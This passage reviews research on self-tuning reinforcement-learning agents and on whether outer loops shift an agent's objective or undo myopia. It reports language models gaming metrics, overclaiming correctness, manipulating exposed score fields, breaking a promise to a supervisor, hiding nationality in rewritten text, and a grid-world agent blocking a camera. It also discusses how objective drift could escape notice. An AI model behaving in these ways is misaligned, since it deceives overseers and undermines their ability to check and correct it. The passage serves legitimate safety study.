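The gains without context are smaller than the variation between runs, which is about 7% for the fixed agent. They may also overstate the benefit of self-tuning, because Luketina and colleagues chose the best of 24 configurations for each tuned agent but the best of only five entropy weights for the fixed one. The gains from context are much too large to be explained by this difference, and the tuned agents with and without context were chosen from the same number of configurations.

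Without context, the learned entropy weight stayed almost constant through every swap, and the agent took longer to recover. With recent rewards as context, the weight rose sharply after each swap and fell again as the agent improved.

A single number adjusted by gradient steps probably changes too slowly for this environment. If the outer loop adjusts the entropy weight through a sigmoid, raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.4 requires moving the underlying number by about 1.8. At the highest outer step size in the search, 0.001, Adam would need around 1,800 updates, more than a quarter of the time between swaps. But the best configuration never used the highest step size, so making the outer loop faster did not help.

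To see what the network had learned, Luketina and colleagues fed it artificial reward histories. It gave the highest entropy weights when rewards were low or falling. It also distinguished between rising and falling histories with the same average, so it was responding to the trend as well as the level. Giving the network more kinds of information usually improved performance, but one input, a summary of which states the agent had visited, hurt it in both versions of this test. That summary had many more numbers than the other inputs and contained little information about how well the agent was doing, so the network probably overfitted to it.

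Context made less difference to a Q-learning agent in the same environment. Without any context, tuning ε by bootstrapped meta-gradients raised the agent's total reward from 0.58 to 1.78 on the paper's scale. Adding recent rewards as context raised it to 1.93. Whether an agent needs context therefore depends on the learning algorithm and the tuned setting as well as on the environment.

### New grid worlds instead of old ones

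In Two Colors, the same two situations alternate on a regular schedule, which makes it easy to learn from earlier swaps. The second environment, Switching MDPs, is less predictable. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is an environment with states, actions and rewards. Every 100,000 steps, the agent enters a grid world drawn at random from a set, each with its own random walls and rewards. If the set contains four grid worlds, the agent visits each about 50 times in a lifetime of 20 million steps, but if it contains 1,000, the agent rarely meets the same one twice.

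The comparison includes only Q-learning agents because the actor-critic agents did very poorly. The table gives the mean total reward over ten seeds, on the paper's scale, with standard deviations.

| How ε is set | 4 grid worlds | 1,000 grid worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed value | 14.8 ± 1.8 | 12.0 ± 1.0 |
| Tuned, no context | 14.8 ± 1.6 | 11.7 ± 0.7 |
| Tuned, recent rewards | 15.0 ± 2.2 | 13.4 ± 0.7 |
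| Tuned, rich context | 16.0 ± 1.4 | 13.6 ± 0.6 |

Tuning without context brought no improvement in either version, even though it had helped the same kind of agent a lot in Two Colors. With 1,000 grid worlds, the rich context raised the total by 13%, well beyond what chance would produce with ten seeds. With four grid worlds, the increase was 9%, but the runs varied so much that it could be due to chance.

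The network can help even when grid worlds do not repeat, because its context describes how well the agent is doing, not which grid world it is in. A run of low rewards calls for exploration whether or not the grid world is familiar. Luketina and colleagues suggest that an agent with only four grid worlds has less to relearn after each change, so a better exploration schedule helps less.

### When the environment changes too fast

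Luketina and colleagues expected self-tuning to become more valuable as changes became more frequent, because no fixed setting would then suit the agent for long. In Switching MDPs, context did help more when changes were more frequent. In Two Colors, bootstrapped tuning with the rich context significantly outperformed a fixed entropy weight when the rewards swapped every 50,000 to 500,000 steps. When they swapped every 25,000 steps, no tuned agent beat the fixed one, with or without context, and when they swapped every 10,000 steps, no agent learned anything.

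When the rewards swap every 25,000 steps, the actor-critic agent has about 1,560 updates to unlearn one policy and learn the opposite. The outer loop evaluates a setting by its effect on these updates, so it has little improvement to measure if the agent has barely begun to recover before the next swap. A fixed entropy weight, chosen by comparing complete lifetimes, does not depend on these measurements.

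## Whether the outer loop changes the agent's goal

Researchers have mostly judged self-tuning by the scores it produces. Safety is a separate matter, because a designer who fixes the outer loss and frees η no longer chooses the loss that trains the agent. The argument for concern has four steps:

1. The designer writes the outer loss and lets the outer loop choose η.
2. The agent's weights change only through the inner loss, at whatever η is current.
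3. Some of the settings in η determine which policy is best.
4. The agent may therefore learn behaviour that suits an objective nobody wrote down or reviewed.

The second step holds by construction, since the outer loop corrects η and leaves θ to the inner loop.

The third step holds for the discount factor γ, a learned reward and the entropy weight relative to the policy weight. Xu and colleagues describe a γ near 1 as giving the agent "a long-sighted goal" and a γ near 0 as giving it a short-sighted one. An agent that tunes only λ and the value weight is much less concerning, because these make no difference to a perfect learner.

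A small difference between the inner and outer losses can change which policy is best. Zahavy and colleagues start the inner loss's discount factor γ at 0.99, a value they chose arbitrarily, while their outer loss on Atari uses 0.995. Suppose an agent can have a reward of 1 now or 2 after 100 steps. At 0.995 the late reward is worth 1.21, so the best policy waits. At 0.99 it is worth 0.73, so the best policy takes the early reward. The designers chose the initial 0.99, but gradient steps set every later value of γ.

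It remains uncertain whether a brief mismatch between the inner and outer losses permanently shapes the agent's behavior or has no lasting effect.

### The outer loss, the inner loss and what the agent pursues

The word "objective" can mean three things in a self-tuned agent, and much of the disagreement about safety comes from mixing them up.

| | What determines it | Whether it changes during a run | Where engineers can find it |
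|---|---|---|---|
| Outer loss | The designer | The formula stays fixed | The configuration file |
| Current inner loss | The outer loop, within limits the designer sets | At nearly every update | A log of η, if they keep one |
| What the trained agent pursues | All the inner updates so far, together with the network and its experience | As the weights change | Only tests of its behaviour or its internal workings |

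Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, explain why the last row needs its own place. A training process selects a model by a base objective. If the resulting model itself searches for actions that serve some objective, they call that the mesa-objective, and it may differ from the base objective even when the model scores well in training. They call the match between the designer's intention and the base objective outer alignment, and the match between the base objective and the mesa-objective inner alignment. (These terms do not correspond to the outer and inner loss. In a self-tuned agent, the base objective that acts directly on the weights is the inner loss.)

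In ordinary training, the loss may not match the designer's intention, and what the agent pursues may not match the loss. Self-tuning splits the loss into an outer loss and an inner loss, which may also not match each other.

Even without an outer loop, an agent can learn to pursue a goal other than the one it was rewarded for. In a well-known example, researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a level. The agent learned to run to the right and ignore the coin. This looked like success until the researchers moved the coin. Changing the discount factor γ would not have fixed this, because running right earned the reward at any γ.

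It is also unclear whether an Atari agent has a goal at all in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. A network that maps screens to actions may have learned a large set of reactions that involve no internal search. The concern about self-tuning doesn't depend on this, because an agent whose reactions suit a short-sighted loss will behave short-sightedly even if it doesn't represent a goal.

### Why the arrangement may be harmless

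There is a strong case for not worrying when the outer loop changes the agent's loss. Engineers who fix γ by hand already train agents on a loss that differs from what they want. They may care about the total score in a game and still use γ = 0.99, because agents trained that way score better. Amit and colleagues' robots even collected the most undiscounted reward when they trained at a lower γ than usual. On this view the inner loss is a tool, and the outer loop adjusts it more often and more precisely than an engineer could. Each adjustment also has to pass a test that the designer wrote, while most hand-set values of γ are never tested this way.

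The outer loop can also choose only within a narrow range. In STAC, γ and λ stay between 0 and 1, and no loss weight can exceed its value in the outer loss. The reward still comes from the game, so the six tuned numbers can change how heavily the agent weighs future reward or how randomly it acts, but they can't give it a goal other than points. Zahavy and colleagues also added a penalty on policy change to the outer loss so that updates to η would disturb the policy as little as possible.

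Finally, self-tuning can correct itself. If a low γ starts to reduce the agent's return under the outer loss, the meta-gradient should raise γ again. In the James Bond run that Zahavy and colleagues plotted, the acting policy's γ ended at γ′. After training, the self-tuned agents also scored higher on the games than untuned ones, which would be unlikely if self-tuning had seriously misdirected many of them.

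This argument is convincing when the agent tunes a few numbers, has a good critic and plays a game whose score is what people care about, but it becomes less convincing as those conditions fail.

### Where the reassurance weakens

The outer loss has a fixed formula, but its value depends on the critic, which the inner loss trains. In the Discounting Chain experiment, the outer loop used γ′ = 1 and still drove agents to a myopic policy, because it relied on a critic that was exact for the wrong γ. So the designer's standard can shift along with η even though nobody has edited the formula. The outer loss is also usually evaluated after only one update, so a good result is weak evidence about the policy that tens of thousands of updates will produce.

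Nor does a fixed outer loss mean that training ends at its minimum. At a fixed batch and with one inner update, both loops come to rest when

∂L/∂θ = 0 and (∂L′/∂θ)(∂²L/∂θ∂η) = 0

The second condition gives one equation per meta-parameter, which makes six in STAC. A minimum of the outer loss would require ∂L′/∂θ = 0, which gives one equation per network weight. The agent can satisfy the six meta-parameter equations and still be far from satisfying the equations for the weights.

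Self-correction may also come too late. Take a choice between a quick option and a slower, better one, and let p be the probability that the agent picks the slower one. If a single number x sets this probability through a sigmoid, the average inner update moves x by αp(1−p)Δ(γ), where Δ(γ) is the extra return from the slower option at discount factor γ. The outer return changes with x at the rate p(1−p)Δ(γ′). The expected signal for raising γ is the product of the two effects:

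α[p(1−p)]² Δ(γ′) dΔ(γ)/dγ

The squared factor falls from 0.0625 when p is 0.5 to about 0.0001 when p is 0.01, a more than 600-fold decrease. Adam rescales small gradients, but it can't separate one from the noise created by all the agent's other choices.

A temporary fall in γ can therefore have a lasting effect. While γ is low, the agent gives up the slower option, and it then rarely gathers the experience that would correct the mistake. Even if γ later returns to γ′ for other reasons, the inner update that should restore the slower option is still proportional to p(1−p), which is 25 times smaller at p = 0.01 than at p = 0.5. If γ ends where it should, as on James Bond, that is good evidence about the final inner loss but weaker evidence about the behaviour the agent learned along the way. An entropy bonus makes the agent less likely to get stuck like this, provided the outer loop doesn't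 shrink the bonus.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that even a well-chosen outer loss is only a proxy for what the designer wants. Zahavy and colleagues set the outer loss's discount factor, γ′, to 0.995 on Atari because that value had improved scores in the earlier work, and to 0.99 for their simulated robots. If the reward itself contains a loophole, the outer loop will favour settings that help the agent exploit it, and high scores will not reveal the problem.

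*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* found this pattern in language models. In four controlled environments, models learned shortcuts such as copying text to please an automatic metric, overclaiming that their answers were correct, and manipulating an exposed score field. In some cases the normal performance score held steady or rose while the shortcut spread. Some shortcuts also became harder to remove once the models had learned them.

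A meta-gradient probably puts more extra pressure on a flawed proxy the more it controls. Tuning six numbers adds little, but a network that issues its own reward at every step, like that of Zheng and colleagues, can steer an agent towards a loophole in much finer detail. The Atari scores can't show whether this is true, because the outer loss is based on the same points as the final test.

### Two studies of what training selects

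Two papers from 2026 examine the remaining gap between the loss and what an agent pursues. Neither studies meta-gradients, and they are relevant to self-tuning only because they look at how reinforcement learning can change what a model responds to while its visible performance looks fine.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that learn from a grader, an automated process that scores their outputs. A model is reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. If the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeker behaves identically to a model that shares the developers' aims, so training scores can't be used to tell them apart.

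The test therefore creates a disagreement. The researchers train two copies of one model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. For one copy, the documents state that the grader rewards one style of code and that users prefer another. For the second copy, the preferences are swapped. If f is the first style, the measure is

rate of f when the grader prefers f − rate of f when the grader prefers the alternative

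A positive gap means the model agrees with the grader. The documents describe only what people and graders prefer, never how models behave, so the model can't just imitate an example.

The method worked only when it named a second party. In early trials with one party, models reasoned that if the grader liked a style, users probably did too, so the method could not distinguish between trying to please the grader and trying to please users. With two parties in conflict, the method passed a check on three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, which the researchers had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership, respectively. On short Python tasks, each version followed the preferences of the party it had been trained to please.

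They then applied the test to checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model's tendency to side with the grader rose during the run, while gaps between other parties stayed comparatively flat. In a further test, of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a restricted tool, and then found that it needed the tool to finish the task. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports that a late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time if the documents had taught it that the grader rewards completing the task, and 9% if they had taught it that the grader rewards honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the effect of the belief grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

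Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested, and the effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the study on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, where the effect did not appear. This was a course project on a different model, so it doesn't refute the o3 result, but it counts against assuming that such training automatically produces reward-seeking.

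*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, addresses the same problem by studying the training process. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The aim is to measure what training is producing instead of arguing about what it ought to produce, so that developers can change the pressure responsible for a bad trait.

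A related paper shows what such bookkeeping looks like. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which biologists devised to describe evolution:

change in average trait = Cov(w, m) + E[w Δm]

Here m measures the trait in each response, and w is the factor by which training makes that response more or less likely, scaled to average 1. If half of a model's responses show a trait and an update gives them w = 1.1 and the others w = 0.9, the covariance is 0.05 and the share showing the trait rises to 55%. The second term covers changes in the trait within responses of the same kind. In the paper's run on school mathematics problems, whether a feature inside the language model correlated with reward at the start was associated with the direction in which it later moved, but not with the size or exact course of the change.

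The same equation suggests that a changing η could matter, because training calculates w from the current return, so changing γ can reverse the sign of a covariance. For instance, if waiting ten steps doubles a reward, waiting is associated with higher return at γ = 0.99 but lower return at γ = 0.9. A long early phase at low γ would therefore favour traits that bring reward soon. This is an inference from the equation, and neither trait paper tests it.

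How changing γ affects an agent's aims also depends on what those aims are. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, describes reinforcement learning as a process that strengthens patterns of thought according to the behaviour they cause. Different aims could cause the same rewarded behaviour. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes, among others, a model that seeks reward over the whole training episode from one that seeks the return on each action. Lowering γ changes the return on an action but not the total reward for the episode, so only the second model would have a reason to act differently.

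Today's self-tuned game agents seem unlikely to be reward-seekers. Nothing suggests that a network trained on one Atari game has any concept of a grader. *Physics of RL*, a LessWrong post with a toy mathematical model, also suggests that reward-seeking becomes more likely as training grows more diverse, and one lifetime in one game is not diverse. A language model with a self-tuned loss would be different. If its loss kept changing, training might favor working out what currently earns reward over fixed habits. This is a conjecture, but it gives developers a reason to run tests like Højmark and colleagues' before they tune a language model's loss this way.

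### What "quietly" means in practice

When the outer loop changes the agent's objective, no person makes the change and the usual records don't show it. The change isn't hidden, though, because the loop is a few lines of code and anyone can print its output.

When an engineer changes γ by hand, the new value normally appears in a configuration file, often with a name and a date. For the settings that STAC tunes, the file contains only the starting values and the values used in the outer loss. The configuration of an Atari run therefore lists two discount factors, 0.99 as the starting value and 0.995 for the outer loss, but the agent may be training with a different one.

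Papers publish the missing values, but as illustrations. Xu and colleagues plot γ and λ for their two small chains, averaged over ten seeds with a band for the middle 60% of runs. This average can hide a run in which the values changed differently from the rest. Zahavy and colleagues plot individual games, which is better. A full record for STACX would still contain 18 curves for each run, or 3,078 curves for three seeds on 57 games, and few people would look at them all.

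If the discount factor γ drifted past a value at which the best policy changes, this would be easy to miss because it could happen quickly. Suppose the agent must choose between a reward now and one twice as large ten steps later. The larger reward is the better choice only while γ is above 0.933. The outer loop adjusts γ through a sigmoid, whose input has to fall by about 2 to lower γ from 0.99 to 0.933. If the gradients all point the same way, Adam takes roughly 2,000 updates to do this at the usual outer step size. With the standard four frames per step, this is about 2.5% of an Atari run, or less than two minutes on the chips that finished a full run in 71 minutes.

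The training plots would not mark the change at γ = 0.933, since γ would pass smoothly through that value. The critic's loss might fall, because a lower γ makes the values it predicts smaller. With a constant reward of 1, the correct value falls from 100 to about 15, so the same percentage error produces a squared error about 45 times smaller. The game score would drop if the agent had already learned to wait. Otherwise it would fail to rise, which can happen for many reasons.

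Plotting γ on an axis from 0 to 1 can make large changes in the agent's horizon hard to see. A fall in γ from 0.995 to 0.99 moves the line by half a percent of the axis's height but cuts the horizon from 200 steps to 100. Plotting the horizon, 1/(1−γ), would make the change obvious.

### Checks on a moving objective

**Bounds** are already in use. The sigmoids of Xu's and Zahavy's groups and AdaGamma's range of 0.9 to 0.999 exclude values that would break training, as intended. Bounds could also be chosen to protect a particular behaviour, though this is still only a proposal. If a reward is m times as large after k steps, waiting is best only when the discount factor γ exceeds m^(−1/k). To keep the agent waiting 100 steps for a doubled reward, γ has to stay above 0.993. A limit that tight gives up most of the benefit of a low γ early in training. A designer who wants a short-sighted agent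 also needs an upper limit on γ, because the outer loop can otherwise raise it.

Limiting each number separately does not limit the objective either. In STAC, the outer weights on the policy and entropy terms are 1 and 0.01. If the outer loop cuts the policy weight by 90% and leaves the entropy weight alone, both stay within bounds, but entropy counts ten times as much relative to reward. For two actions whose expected returns differ by 0.2, the policy that maximizes this new objective picks the worse action about 12% of the time, up from practically never. Limiting the ratio of the two weights would prevent this.

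Researchers routinely **log η** to plot it. The log takes almost no storage, since six numbers at each of some 78,000 updates come to about two megabytes. The plots don't show whether the log would also work as an alarm, with thresholds that stop the run or alert a person. A setting that stays at its limit should trigger a separate alert. In AdaGamma's failed held-out test, γ stayed at its minimum of 0.9, a valid value throughout. For a learned reward or target network, a log of the weights would be unreadable, so engineers would have to record the network's output on a fixed set of situations.

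Researchers have tested **freezing η** for its effect on performance, but not on safety. Scores fell when Wang and colleagues retrained agents with γ fixed at AdaGamma's average, and when Cho and colleagues retrained theirs with the coefficients fixed at their final learned values. Another variant, so far only a proposal, is to switch to the outer settings late in a run so that the agent finishes training on a loss that people have reviewed. This would correct habits that the agent still varies, but would be slow to revive an option it has almost stopped trying.

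**Replaying a recorded schedule** means training a new agent on the saved path of η with the outer loop switched off. François-Lavet and colleagues' hand-written schedule for γ shows that agents can learn on a preset path, but replaying a self-tuned path is best treated as a proposal. If the new agent behaves like the old one, engineers have a fixed schedule that they can read, edit and run again. If it doesn't, the original path was probably a response to one agent's particular errors, and engineers would learn little about the next run by reviewing it.

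Every Atari test measures the policy against a fixed reference objective, since the final game score doesn't depend on η. To detect a change of objective, the reference should also measure something the outer loss leaves out and should not rely on the agent's own critic. Calian and colleagues did part of this by reporting violations of a limit separately from reward.

A more targeted test, so far only a suggestion, would follow the logic of Højmark and colleagues and give the agent a decision where the objectives favour different choices. Testers could offer it a small reward now or double that reward after k steps, and lengthen the delay until it stops waiting. An agent that waits 20 steps but no longer is acting as if γ were about 0.966. Testers could compare that figure with the γ in the log and the γ′ in the configuration file. An unfamiliar test might confuse a game agent for reasons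 unrelated to patience. A language model might instead recognise such a choice as a test and pick the answer it thinks the testers want, as Højmark and colleagues found in some cases.

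## Evidence that an outer loop can undo deliberate short-sightedness

Designers sometimes want an agent to ignore the future, so that it gains nothing from changing the situations it will meet later. The obvious way to train such a myopic agent is to set γ = 0, which makes rewards beyond the present step count for nothing. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020), agents trained this way behaved myopically, but when the researchers added an outer loop, many learned to give up reward now for more reward later. These outer loops did not use meta-gradients, so the results apply only partly to self-tuning.

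### Why myopia can be useful

Suppose a program recommends news articles and is scored on how well it predicts what each user will click. It can raise its score by predicting better or by making its users more predictable, for example by driving away those whose clicks are hard to guess. Making users more predictable only raises later scores, so training on the current click alone doesn't reward it.

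*MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval; Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) deliberately limits an agent's horizon to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which the agent earns high reward in a way its designers don't want, through a strategy that needs at least two steps. The agent trains with γ = 0, and part of its reward is an overseer's approval, which is higher for actions that look useful for the future. The agent can still learn long plans, but only those whose steps make sense to the overseer.

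Farquhar and colleagues prove that, when choosing an action, a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It can still gain by misleading the overseer about the present action. They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks, using the same rewards for both:

- A language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower, but the code did better on separate, high-quality tests.
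- A language model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then made decisions from the rewritten text. The data rewarded using nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide this information in its wording, and with MONA it did not.
- In a grid world, the agent had to push one box into a hole watched by a camera. With ordinary training, it learned to block the camera and score twice. With MONA, it pushed in a single box.

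Heath (2026) reports in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* that the data released with MONA for a neural-network version of the third task show a hacking rate of 91.5% with ordinary training and 0% with MONA. Heath then replaced the exact approval signal with learned ones. The agents still did not hack, but the best of them behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for exact approval. These agents trained for at most 3,072 steps instead of about a million, so they probably did not have time to learn the task.

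MONA prevents hacking only if the horizon stays short and approval does not depend on what actually happens after the action. In the grid world, hacking became more likely as Farquhar and colleagues lengthened the horizon. When they computed approval by letting a frozen model finish the loan task and scoring its decision, the agent again learned to pass on the applicant's nationality.

Because a MONA agent is myopic, it can't learn a brilliant strategy that its overseer fails to recognise. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend the method for the systems of 2025, and Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a naive version could leave agents unable to plan ahead. A designer who accepts these limitations needs the agent to stay myopic throughout training.

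### Incentives that are present but hidden

Krueger and colleagues use the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change in an algorithm's inputs caused by its own behaviour. Such a shift can be desirable, as when an effective collision alarm reduces near-collisions and so changes the data it receives. The news program that drives away unpredictable users also changes its own data, but in a way its designers did not intend.

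They distinguish three conditions:

- An incentive is **present** if the behaviour would improve the learner's performance.
- It is **revealed** if the learner would come to show the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training. Otherwise it is hidden.
- It is **pursued** if the learner actually shows the behaviour.

The news program always has an incentive to drive away unpredictable users, because it would score higher with fewer of them. Myopic training is supposed to hide this incentive. Even if something reveals it, the program may not act on it, perhaps because it cannot learn which articles drive people away.

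A learner's failure to pursue an incentive is therefore weak evidence that the incentive is hidden. So Krueger and colleagues built two very simple environments, which they call unit tests, where a learner should easily find any behaviour that its training rewards.

### Population-based training

The outer loop in most of their experiments was population-based training. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, developed it to tune settings while a group of networks trains in parallel. In Krueger and colleagues' version, each agent makes T inner updates, where T is called the interval. The algorithm then does three things:

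1. It scores every agent.
2. It replaces the weights and settings of the worst 20% with copies from the best 20%.
3. It makes small random changes to the settings, but not to the weights.

The score can differ from the loss the agents train on. Jaderberg and colleagues consider this a strength, since engineers often care about something other than the training loss, such as translation quality. It is a risk for a myopic agent, because setting γ = 0 in the inner loss does not limit what the score rewards.

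Copying weights also lets the outer loop influence behaviour directly. If one agent happens to act in a way that scores well, the algorithm can spread that behaviour through the population, even if every inner update makes it less likely.

### A game against one's past self

The reinforcement-learning test is based on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Here the agent plays against its own previous action, which it cannot observe. The table gives its reward.

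| Previous action | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Whatever the agent did before, cooperating lowers its current reward by 1/2 and raises its next reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, while one that always defects averages −1/2. With γ = 0, the next reward does not count, so the agent should defect. Cooperation counts as failure in this test because it means the agent is giving up immediate reward to increase its own future reward.

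The policy was a single number, which a sigmoid turned into the probability of defecting. The inner loop trained the policy at γ = 0 with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm. Population-based training tuned only the learning rate and scored each agent by its reward on the last step of the interval.

Without an outer loop, the agents almost always learned to defect, as intended. With population-based training, agents in large populations often cooperated, although their rewards and discount factor were unchanged. Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000. Larger populations cooperated more, presumably because they are more likely to contain an unusually cooperative agent for the algorithm to copy. Shorter intervals also led to more cooperation, since they let the outer loop copy agents more often.

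### Why a one-step interval was enough

Agents also cooperated when the interval was a single step (T = 1). This is surprising because the score then contains only one reward, so if the outer loop undid the myopia only by looking further ahead, the myopia should have remained.

Krueger and colleagues attribute this to a correlation between an agent's current policy and its previous action. An agent that usually cooperates has probably just cooperated, so its latest reward is likely to be 0, while a habitual defector's is likely to be −1/2. The outer loop compares agents with different histories, and the cooperators score higher, even though each of them would have earned 1/2 more on that step by defecting.

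A small example, adapted from theirs, shows how cooperation survives. Five agents all cooperate and earn 0. One starts defecting and earns 1/2, so the algorithm copies it over one of the others. The copy also earns 1/2 on its first step, because the agent it replaced had just cooperated. After that, both defectors earn −1/2 per step while the three cooperators still earn 0. The algorithm then copies cooperators over the defectors, and within a few steps all five cooperate again.

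Krueger and colleagues also tried replacing population-based training, which copies agents, with a second REINFORCE loop that adjusted the agent's policy to increase total reward over the last T steps. Agents again learned to cooperate, but only when T was greater than one. An outer loop can therefore undo myopia without copying agents, provided its score includes the delayed benefit.

Correlation alone can also produce non-myopic behaviour, even with γ = 0 and no outer loop. In another control, 30 Q-learning agents with this setup took the action with the higher estimated reward 90% of the time and chose at random otherwise. Ten ended up cooperating most of the time. When the estimate for defecting became the higher one, the agent defected repeatedly, earned −1/2 each time after the first, and so lowered that estimate again. The two estimates stayed close together, at about −0.07. The researchers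 had given these agents a favourable start, with one artificial memory of a bad result from defecting and a first round that counted as following cooperation. Without that start, every agent learned to defect.

### A prediction test and a simulated news service

In the other unit test, the learner makes predictions but takes no actions. Each round, it predicts two random numbers that both average 0, and its loss is the squared error. The best prediction for the current round is 0 for both. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly 0 in the next round instead of having variance σ². A prediction just above 0.5 therefore raises the expected squared error by about 0.25 in the current round and lowers it by σ² in the next.

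Learners trained by ordinary gradient descent predicted values near 0, as intended. When population-based training tuned their learning rate, learners in large populations often predicted more than 0.5 for the second number. This made their current prediction worse but the next one easier.

Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, a user arrives, and the program puts one article at the top of the page and learns from what the user clicks. Showing an article slightly increases that user type's interest in similar articles. It also changes how often users of that type return, depending on how much the article interests them, and so changes the mix of users the program sees.

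The experiment consisted of 20 trials with 20 programs each, with and without population-based training. Every ten steps, the outer loop copied the most accurate programs over the least accurate ones, without tuning any settings. Accuracy rose faster with copying, but the mix of users and their interests also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, the audience usually consisted of a single type of user.

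More accurate programs might change their audience more simply because they choose more appealing articles, so Krueger and colleagues compared programs at the same accuracy. Programs trained with the outer loop caused less change than the others below 60% accuracy and more change above it. The researchers suggest that only fairly strong programs can exploit the incentive. This evidence is weaker than that from the unit tests because a more uniform audience is easier to predict, so accuracy, which the comparison holds fixed, is partly a result of the change being measured.

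The simulation is also crude. Its design made every program change its users, and the outer loop only made the change faster or larger. The results were similar for other settings as long as the users started evenly mixed and the audience changed faster than individual interests did.

### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping as a remedy. It trains N learners in N copies of the environment and moves each learner to a different copy at every step. A learner that cooperates gives up some reward, but the next learner to enter that copy receives the benefit. If the outer loop compares the two learners, cooperation now lowers the cooperator's relative score.

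When N is larger than the interval, no learner returns to the same copy before the next outer step. In both unit tests, swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to its level without an outer loop. It worked less well with ten agents and a one-step interval, where cooperation still reached up to 20%. Swapping also stopped all the Q-learning agents from settling on cooperation.

Swapping did not work for the news service. With population-based training, it made no significant difference to how fast or how far the audience changed. Without population-based training, it mainly made learning harder. Over time, each copy of the service developed its own mix of users, so the best article in one copy could be a poor choice in another. Krueger and colleagues consider swapping unsuitable for such cases, which are closer to real use than the unit tests.

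### How much of this applies to meta-gradients

Both of the outer loops that undid myopia could change the agent's weights directly. A meta-gradient changes only η, and θ changes only through inner updates. In the game against its past self, an agent with γ fixed at 0 gets updates that make it defect more on average. An outer loop that tunes only the step size can slow this by shrinking the steps, but it cannot teach a defecting agent to cooperate.

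Tuning the loss weights gives the outer loop more influence. With a policy weight of 1 and an entropy weight of 0.01, the best myopic policy practically never cooperates. If the outer loop cut the policy weight to 0.01 and left the entropy weight unchanged, the best policy would be far more random and would cooperate 38% of the time. Added randomness could not raise cooperation above 50%.

A learned reward can undo the myopia completely, even with γ fixed at 0. A bonus of more than 1/2 for cooperating makes cooperation the better choice on the current step. If the outer loss counts later rewards, a meta-gradient would favour such a bonus. In a system like MONA, this would amount to making approval depend on outcomes, and Farquhar and colleagues saw hacking return under that condition.

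The most direct route is to tune γ itself. Cooperating changes the agent's discounted return by γ − 1/2, so it pays as soon as γ exceeds 1/2. By the standard of the outer loss, it is worth γ′ − 1/2, or 0.49 at γ′ = 0.99. The earlier formula for a choice between a quick option and a slower, better one applies here too, with p as the probability of cooperating and Δ(γ) = γ − 1/2. The expected signal for raising γ becomes

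α[p(1−p)]²(γ′ − 1/2)

This is positive whenever γ′ is above 1/2, whatever the current value of γ, so the outer loop would tend to raise γ. Once γ passed 1/2, the inner loop would itself train the agent to cooperate. When γ′ = 0, the signal is negative and the outer loop would help keep the agent myopic.

An outer loop that looks only one update ahead can still undo deliberate short-sightedness. Bonnet and colleagues describe meta-gradient updates as very local and myopic, but the test after that one update can cover many steps of the game. It covered 20 steps in the Atari experiments with STACX, while the delayed benefit of cooperating arrives after a single step. This matches the REINFORCE control, in which the number of rewards in the score determined whether agents cooperated.

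In practice, the effect could be slow or fail to appear. The signal almost vanishes when p is small, so an agent that has already learned to defect might never change. If γ starts at 0.01 and the outer loop adjusts it through a sigmoid, Adam would take about 4,600 updates to reach 0.5 at the usual outer step size, or about 6% of an Atari run, even if every gradient pointed the same way. The outer return must also include the next real reward. Using the critic's estimate instead would miss the benefit, because when an agent cannot observe its previous action, the estimate is the same after cooperating as after defecting. In other environments, a critic trained for the wrong discount factor can push γ down and accidentally preserve the myopia.

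No published study appears to have run Krueger and colleagues' tests with a meta-gradient outer loop. The closest evidence is the Snake experiment by Bonnet, Midgley and Laterre, in which a far-sighted outer loss raised a low γ. The rise was intended there, but it would be a failure in an agent meant to stay short-sighted.

Researchers could test this directly with little effort by training agents on the game with γ starting near 0 and comparing γ′ = 0 with γ′ = 0.99. A control group would keep γ fixed at 0 and tune only the step size. If the calculation above is right, agents should learn to cooperate only when γ is tunable and γ′ is high.

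Until someone runs such a test, a designer who wants a myopic agent should keep γ and the reward out of η. An upper limit on γ is a weaker safeguard, because the safe limit depends on how large the later gain is relative to the immediate loss. An action that lowers reward by c now and raises it by b at the next step increases the discounted return once γ exceeds c/b. That threshold is 1/2 in the game, but only 0.01 if the gain is 100 times the loss.

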